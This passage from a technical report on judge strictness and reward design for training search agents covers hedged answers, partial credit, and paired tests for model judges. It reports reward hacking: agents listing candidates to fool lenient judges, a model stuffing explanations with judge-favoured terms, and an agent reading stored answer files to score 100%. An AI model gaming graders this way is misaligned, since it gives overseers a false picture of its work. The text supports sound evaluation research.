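If single-answer and list questions have different scoring rules, the agent needs some idea of which rule applies. The question often makes this clear, as in "Which three countries", but not always. One *DeepSearchQA* question asks for cities that meet criteria on house prices, green space, employment and clean air zones, without indicating how many cities qualify.

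A "single answer" label would help the agent choose the right format, but it would also give away that exactly one city passes. An agent left with two cities would know it had made a mistake, and an agent that had found one could stop. Revealing the exact number of answers would help the agent even more, because deciding when a list is complete is part of what the benchmark tests. It would also encourage guessing under an all-or-nothing score, since an agent that knows there are five answers and has found four loses nothing by adding a random fifth.

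Wrong expectations about the number of correct answers can also do harm. In one *MExAS* task, Opus 5.5 told its helpers to expect errors in about half of a set of clinical notes, when only 3.8% contained one. The final list included 96.7% of the faulty notes, but nearly half of the notes on it had no errors.

Li gives the label only to the grader. The agent gets the same instructions for every question, including one to separate answers with commas if the question calls for several, so it must work out what the user wants from the wording, as it would in ordinary use. Zhang, Niu and colleagues also used one prompt for all their questions, in which they asked for up to three answers and told the agent to justify each one if the question was ambiguous.

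For ambiguous questions, a label taken from the key would be misleading or too helpful. Under the original key, the record label question would get the label "single answer", which would discourage the agent from reporting Sony. Under the extended key, it would get "several answers", which would reveal the ambiguity that the agent should notice itself. It is safer to take the label from a model that reads only the question and decides whether it asks for one thing or a list, because that label can't reveal anything from the key.

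The record label question asks for one owner, so this model would classify it as "single answer". The developer could then keep the commit-to-one rule but accept any answer in the extended key. "Warner Music Group" and "Sony Music Entertainment" would each earn full marks, a hedge would earn nothing, and the agent could describe the other reading in its explanation. This approach would give up the main advantage of F1, which is the extra reward for finding the second company. Zhang, Niu and colleagues changed the keys and the reward together, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from better keys alone.

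## Choosing and checking the judge's strictness during training

A developer can make a judge stricter or more lenient by rewording its instructions, but reducing one kind of error often increases the other. The better balance depends on how hard the questions are and whether the agent can cause the errors by how it words its answers.

### Random errors

Let $f$ be the judge's false-positive rate, as a share of wrong answers, and $n$ its false-negative rate, as a share of right ones. A right answer earns $1-n$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$, so the two differ by $1-n-f$. An agent that is right with probability $p$ averages

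$$q = f + (1-n-f)\,p$$

The expected reward rises with $p$ as long as $f + n < 1$. So if the judge's errors are random, the most accurate agent still gets the highest expected reward, and the errors only slow learning by shrinking the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in a large group the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by $(1-n-f)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The table gives this advantage gap for two hypothetical judges. The strict one accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. The lenient one accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones.

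| Agent's accuracy on the question | Advantage gap, strict | Advantage gap, lenient | Accepted answers that are right, strict | Accepted answers that are right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.31 | 2.11 | 68% | 26% |
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.67 | 98% | 87% |
| 80% | 1.63 | 2.13 | 99% | 96% |

The lenient judge has the larger difference in reward, 0.83 against 0.78, but gives a much weaker signal on the hardest question. On that question, wrong answers outnumber right ones by 19 to 1, so most of the answers it accepts are wrong. The lenient judge does better on the easiest question, because there are few wrong answers to accept and many right ones for the strict judge to reject. Browsing questions are usually hard for an agent in training, which favours a strict judge.

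A lenient judge can still look better early in training because it leaves fewer groups without reward. At 5% accuracy, it accepts at least one response in 82% of groups of eight, compared with 39% for the strict judge. But in well over half of the groups the lenient judge rewards, none of the eight responses is right. Adding aliases to the answer key is a safer way to get more rewarded groups, since good aliases lower $n$ without raising $f$.

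### Errors that the agent's wording can cause

Suppose three of eight rollouts answer "Xiaohongshu", two answer "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" and three answer "Lemon8", and the judge wrongly accepts exactly one of the five failing responses. The table gives the average advantage for each answer when the wrongly accepted response is equally likely to be any of the five, and when it is always a hedge.

| Final answer | Rollouts | No mistake | Mistake at random | Mistake always on a hedge |
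|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | 3 | +1.29 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Xiaohongshu or Lemon8 | 2 | −0.77 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lemon8 | 3 | −0.77 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The judge makes one mistake in both cases, so its measured error rate is the same. When the mistake is random, the reward discourages hedges and plain wrong answers equally. But when the mistake always falls on a hedge, an agent that would have answered "Lemon8" gets more reward by adding the second name.

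False negatives can be just as systematic. If all eight rollouts end in "Little Red Book" and the judge doesn't recognise it as another name for Xiaohongshu, all rewards and advantages are 0, and the agent learns nothing from eight successful searches. If one of the eight ends in "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" and the judge accepts it, the update trains the agent toward the hedge and away from the seven correct answers.

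An alias missing from the answer key can also affect which questions a developer uses. Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than the one they were training, try each WebPuzzle question four times. They labelled a question an outlier if all four attempts failed, as happened with 7,345 of the 23,684 training questions. A question could get this label because it was very hard or because its key lacked the name that DeepSeek-R1 gave. They then chose 7,000 questions for training, of which only 1,000 were outliers.

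A judge can have a low overall error rate and still accept many hedged answers. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of plain wrong answers and 60% of lists of candidates, and lists make up 5% of the failing responses before training. Its false-positive rate is 4.9%. If training turns all the failing responses into lists, the rate rises to 60%, although the judge hasn't changed.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a model that found such a weakness in a judge of legal reviews. The model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that looked for faulty contract clauses, and the system kept the versions that scored better. The judge compared the agent's explanations with human reviewers' and gave extra weight to certain terms. The model made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to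 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying faulty clauses. Wahi's system changed instructions rather than a model's parameters, but reinforcement learning also favours whatever raises the score.

### DeepDiver's switch from loose to strict grading

Shi and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of loose and strict grading for a search agent. They trained DeepDiver with a loose grader, and the agent's reward stopped rising after about 80 training steps. They checked the learning rate, the variety of the agent's attempts, the search environment and the gradients, but found no obvious problem. They then continued training the agent from step 80 to step 120 in two separate runs, one with the loose grader and one with a strict grader.

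| Test set | Loose grader, steps 80 to 120 | Strict grader, steps 80 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| WebPuzzle (275 questions) | Almost no gain on 29.1% | Rise from 29.1% to 37.6% |
| FRAMES-zh-230 (230 questions that need several searches) | Fall of 7 points | Further rise |

Under the loose grader's prompt, a conclusion scores 6 or 7 out of 10, the lowest scores that earned the reward, if it doesn't conflict with the reference answer or if one contains the other. It scores 5 if it leaves something out or adds something. "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" fits both descriptions, so it could earn the full reward or none, depending on which the grader applied. "A Chinese social media app" doesn't conflict with the reference answer either, so a vague answer could also have reached 6. The prompt also instructs the grader to treat the reference answer as supporting information.

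The strict grader required a response to match the reference answer and meet the checklist in at least two of three rounds, so an answer that merely avoided a contradiction should have failed.

Majority voting reduces occasional errors but can make frequent ones more common. If each of three rounds independently accepts a hedge with probability $v$, the majority accepts it with probability $3v^2 - 2v^3$. An acceptance rate of 10% per round therefore falls to 2.8%, but a rate of 70% rises to 78.4%. All three rounds used Qwen-Turbo, so their errors probably overlapped and voting probably helped less than the formula implies.

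The gain of 8.5 points on WebPuzzle, about 23 questions, is good evidence that stricter grading helped this agent at this stage. It is weaker evidence of why, because the two graders differed in scale, wording and number of rounds, and Shi and colleagues didn't count hedged answers. The strict grader also did the evaluation, so for the agent trained with it, the final score came from the same kind of verdicts it had trained on. Some of that agent's advantage may come from learning what Qwen-Turbo accepts under those prompts.

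The case for starting with a loose grader is even weaker. DeepDiver scored 27.9% on WebPuzzle before reinforcement learning, so 80 steps of loose grading added only 1.2 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that loose grading made early training more stable, which is plausible because many groups would otherwise earn no reward. But their comparison began at step 80 and didn't include an agent graded strictly from the start.

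They also tested DeepDiver and two earlier search agents, R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher, on an English translation of WebPuzzle, and graded the results with the judges from all three projects.

| Agent | DeepDiver's judge | R1-Searcher's judge | DeepResearcher's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 6.5% | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| DeepResearcher | 5.5% | 15.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepDiver | 21.1% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

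DeepDiver's score varies by 25 points depending on the judge, about three times the gain from switching to strict grading. On 300 HotpotQA questions, DeepDiver came first under two of the judges but last under R1-Searcher's, scoring 44.0% against 54.7% and 54.8% for the other two agents. We can't tell from these figures which judge was right, but they are a strong reason to evaluate an agent with at least one judge that wasn't used to train it.

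### Partial credit in LexiHorizon

Some developers use graded scores instead of a single pass mark. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a search agent with 9 billion parameters and had a model judge score each final answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The levels run from incorrect through minimally, partially and mostly correct to fully correct. If $y$ is the score and $N$ the number of tool calls, the reward is

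$$R = 0.9\,y\,\bigl(1 + \min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\bigr)$$

before penalties for repetition and formatting errors and a cap on the total. The bracket adds a bonus for searching, which reaches its maximum of 15% at 30 calls. The bonus is available at any score above 0, so an agent can't earn it with an answer that the judge considers entirely wrong.

A vague answer gets some reward if the judge considers it minimally correct. Suppose "a Chinese social media app" scores 0.25, for a reward of about 0.26 after 30 tool calls. If a wrong name scores 0, an agent whose best candidate has a 5% chance of being right would average 0.05 by naming it. The vague answer scores higher on average whenever the best candidate's chance of being right is below 25%.

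Lists can also benefit from partial credit. Suppose the agent's three candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, and a list that contains the right name gets half credit. Listing all three then has an expected reward of 0.40, the same as answering with only the first. If such a list scores 0.75 instead, its expected reward rises to 0.60.

The bonus is proportional to the score, so on its own it doesn't make a vague answer more attractive than a right one. However, Nong and colleagues used a method related to GRPO that also divides by the group's standard deviation, with 16 rollouts per question. If one rollout earns minimal credit and the other 15 earn nothing, its advantage is +3.87, the same as a fully right answer would get in its place. If all 16 give the same vague answer, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so the update favours the rollouts that made more tool calls.

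LexiHorizon scored higher than its starting model on all three test sets, including 38.5% against 36.4% on BrowseComp-ZH. But the ablation tests changed how much text the agent could keep in context, not the reward, so they can't show whether partial credit helped or hurt. For a question with one short answer, a safer reward would give partial credit only to a response that identifies a single entity. The judge could then still give partial credit to a response that names the right person but gets a date slightly wrong, for example, and give nothing to one that names only a category.

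Neither DeepDiver nor LexiHorizon documents a browsing agent that learned to list candidates because a model judge accepted the lists. The closest case is in A²Search, where agents gave more answers when the reward, based on answer-level F1, penalized extra guesses only slightly.

### Rewards in newer training environments

Search agents can learn from text comparison as well as from model judges. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains agents in fictional worlds, lets them give several answers separated by commas, and rewards them by F1. It treats F1 as identical to exact match when a question has one right answer, but this is true only if the agent also gives one answer. If only one name in "Xiaohongshu, Lemon8" is right, the response scores 0.67 under answer-level F1 and 0 under exact match.

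On December 1, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI released DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters that scores 44.6% on BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it to imitate a stronger model. To make the training questions, another research agent explored a collection of documents, gathered information that the trained agent wouldn't receive, and used it to write each question and its verifier, the check that scores the answer. This is a good time to record aliases and plausible wrong candidates, because the relevant documents are already available.

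According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, search fees in the experiments came to $17.52 when the trained agent searched a stored collection of pages, compared with $4,548 on the live web. A developer could use such a setup to train one agent with a lenient judge and another with a strict one, on the same questions and pages, and compare how many names each gives in its answers. This would directly test whether lenient judging leads agents to hedge, though computing and judging would still cost money.

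### Paired test cases

Before training, a developer can test the judge on pairs of responses to the same question, one that should pass and one that should fail. The two responses should be worded as similarly as possible, so that the judge has to rely on their meaning.

| Should pass | Should fail | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Xiaohongshu (小红书)" | "Xiaohongshu (Lemon8)" | An alias or a rival in brackets |
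| "Xiaohongshu, not Lemon8" | "Xiaohongshu, if not Lemon8" | The rival is ruled out or still possible |
| "Probably Little Red Book" | "Probably Little Red Book or Lemon8" | Doubt about one candidate or a choice of two |
| "Little Red Book, an app from Shanghai" | "An app from Shanghai" | A description with or without a name |
| "149 RMB" | "Between 140 and 160 RMB" | Another name for the currency or a range |

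The judge gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything therefore scores 0, even though it judges half of the individual responses correctly.

Some of the failing responses should come from the agent's own attempts, since training can most easily reinforce forms the agent already produces. Invented examples are useful for forms that are rare at first. People should label all the responses before they see the judge's verdicts. The developer has to decide beforehand how to treat borderline forms such as "Most likely Xiaohongshu, possibly Lemon8".

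The pairs give separate estimates of both error rates. To estimate a rate of about $r$ to within $d$ on either side, with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

test cases. For a rate near 10%, that is 139 cases for a margin of 5 percentage points and 385 for a margin of 3. These numbers assume that the cases are independent, so each pair should use a different question.

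Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs, and the judge accepts 12 of the hedged or vague answers and rejects 18 of the right ones. The table uses Wilson's formula, a standard method that works well for small rates.

| Error | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| False negatives | 18 of 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |

The developer should calculate the judge's acceptance rate separately for each form of failing response, because an agent can learn to use whichever form passes most often. If the set contains five equally common forms, and the judge accepts half of the responses of one form and none of the others, the average over all failing responses is only 10%. Calculating separate rates takes more cases.

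About 100 cases for each form of hedged answer would be enough to detect serious problems. If the judge accepts 10 of 100 five-name lists that contain the right name, the 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. The whole interval is below 20%, the rate above which an agent with five equally likely candidates would earn more reward by listing them all than by naming one. Vague answers need a stricter test because they can earn more than a specific answer at much lower acceptance rates. Even if the judge accepts none of 100 vague answers, its true acceptance rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent whose best candidate has a 2% chance of being right would earn more on average by answering vaguely.

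### Tuning the judge on one set and testing it on another

Rewording the judge's prompt until it passes pairs it had failed may make the prompt suit those pairs better than other responses. Wahi found such a difference with a judge that rated the quality of software code from 1 to 5. With a prompt tuned on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the reference rating for 80% of those 15, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its ratings for the first 15 stayed the same, it matched the reference for just 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

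Part of the drop in agreement may come from the reference ratings. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39. Matching a rating exactly on a five-point scale is also harder than agreeing on whether a name is correct, so a browsing judge may not lose as much agreement. But even without overfitting, the first result was too uncertain to rely on, because 80% of 15 is only 12 directories and the 95% interval runs from 55% to 93%.

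A developer should therefore set aside part of the paired test set before changing the prompt. All responses to the same question have to stay on the same side of the split. In Wahi's system for improving agents, the models that propose changes never see the held-out cases, and the system uses only the overall pass rate on those cases. A developer who reads the held-out failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them needs new held-out cases.

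Rewording may also achieve little. Wahi revised the code judge's instructions in four rounds, and none raised agreement above the original 46.3%. A fifth change, which made the judge write its explanation before its rating, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The improvement amounts to five directories, so it is weak evidence, but the change is easy to make. BrowseComp's prompt already puts the reasoning before the verdict.

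### What to track during training

A test set made before training can miss forms of answer that become common only later, so the developer also needs measurements from the training run itself. The usual measurements aren't specific enough. Shi and colleagues, for example, plotted reward, tool calls, response length and several technical measures. Response length wouldn't reveal a hedge like "or Lemon8", because the response also includes the agent's reasoning, which is much longer.

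The table lists more specific measures for questions with a single answer. Each one can also rise for a harmless reason, so someone has to read a sample of the responses that caused the increase.

| Measure | Possible sign of hedging | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different entities named per answer | It rises, especially on hard questions | The program counts an alias as a second entity |
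| Words in the answer field | It rises along with the reward | The agent adds aliases or a short description |
| Accepted answers that a second judge rejects | The share rises | The second judge doesn't know a new alias |
| Reward lost when only the first name remains | The loss grows | The first name is an alias that the judge misses |

For the last measure, a program takes a sample of stored answers, deletes everything after the first name in each, and has the judge grade them again. If the judge accepts 46% of the full answers and 41% of the shortened ones, the extra text accounts for five percentage points of reward. The developer can check how much of that came from rival candidates and how much from aliases. This measure needs no new searches, so the developer can repeat it throughout training.

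The second judge should use a different model and a different prompt, and its verdicts should never enter the reward. It should also be checked with the paired test, in case it shares the first judge's weaknesses. Its verdicts are most informative on answers the first judge accepted. Suppose it rejects 8 of 200 such answers (4%) at the start of training and 24 of 200 (12%) later. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 3 to 13 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

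Wahi also recommends planting a few test cases that no honest system can pass. In one evaluation, an agent found stored answer files and scored 100% on 47 cases, including one whose reference answer made no sense. Without access to the files, it scored 68.1%. A developer training a browsing agent could give a few questions reference answers that fit none of the clues and exclude those questions from the training updates. If the judge accepts an answer to one of them, either the judge is ignoring the reference answer or the reference answer has leaked.

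If the measures do indicate hedging, the developer can return to a version of the agent from before the rise and continue training with a stricter judge. Regrading stored rollouts with that judge first will show how many groups would get no reward. A program that counts entities can also reject any answer that names two competing entities, even if the judge accepts it. Wahi likewise lets a failed mechanical check override a model's approval. After any such change, the developer should rerun the paired test and check the aliases as well as the hedges, because the stricter judge may now reject an alias such as "Little Red Book".
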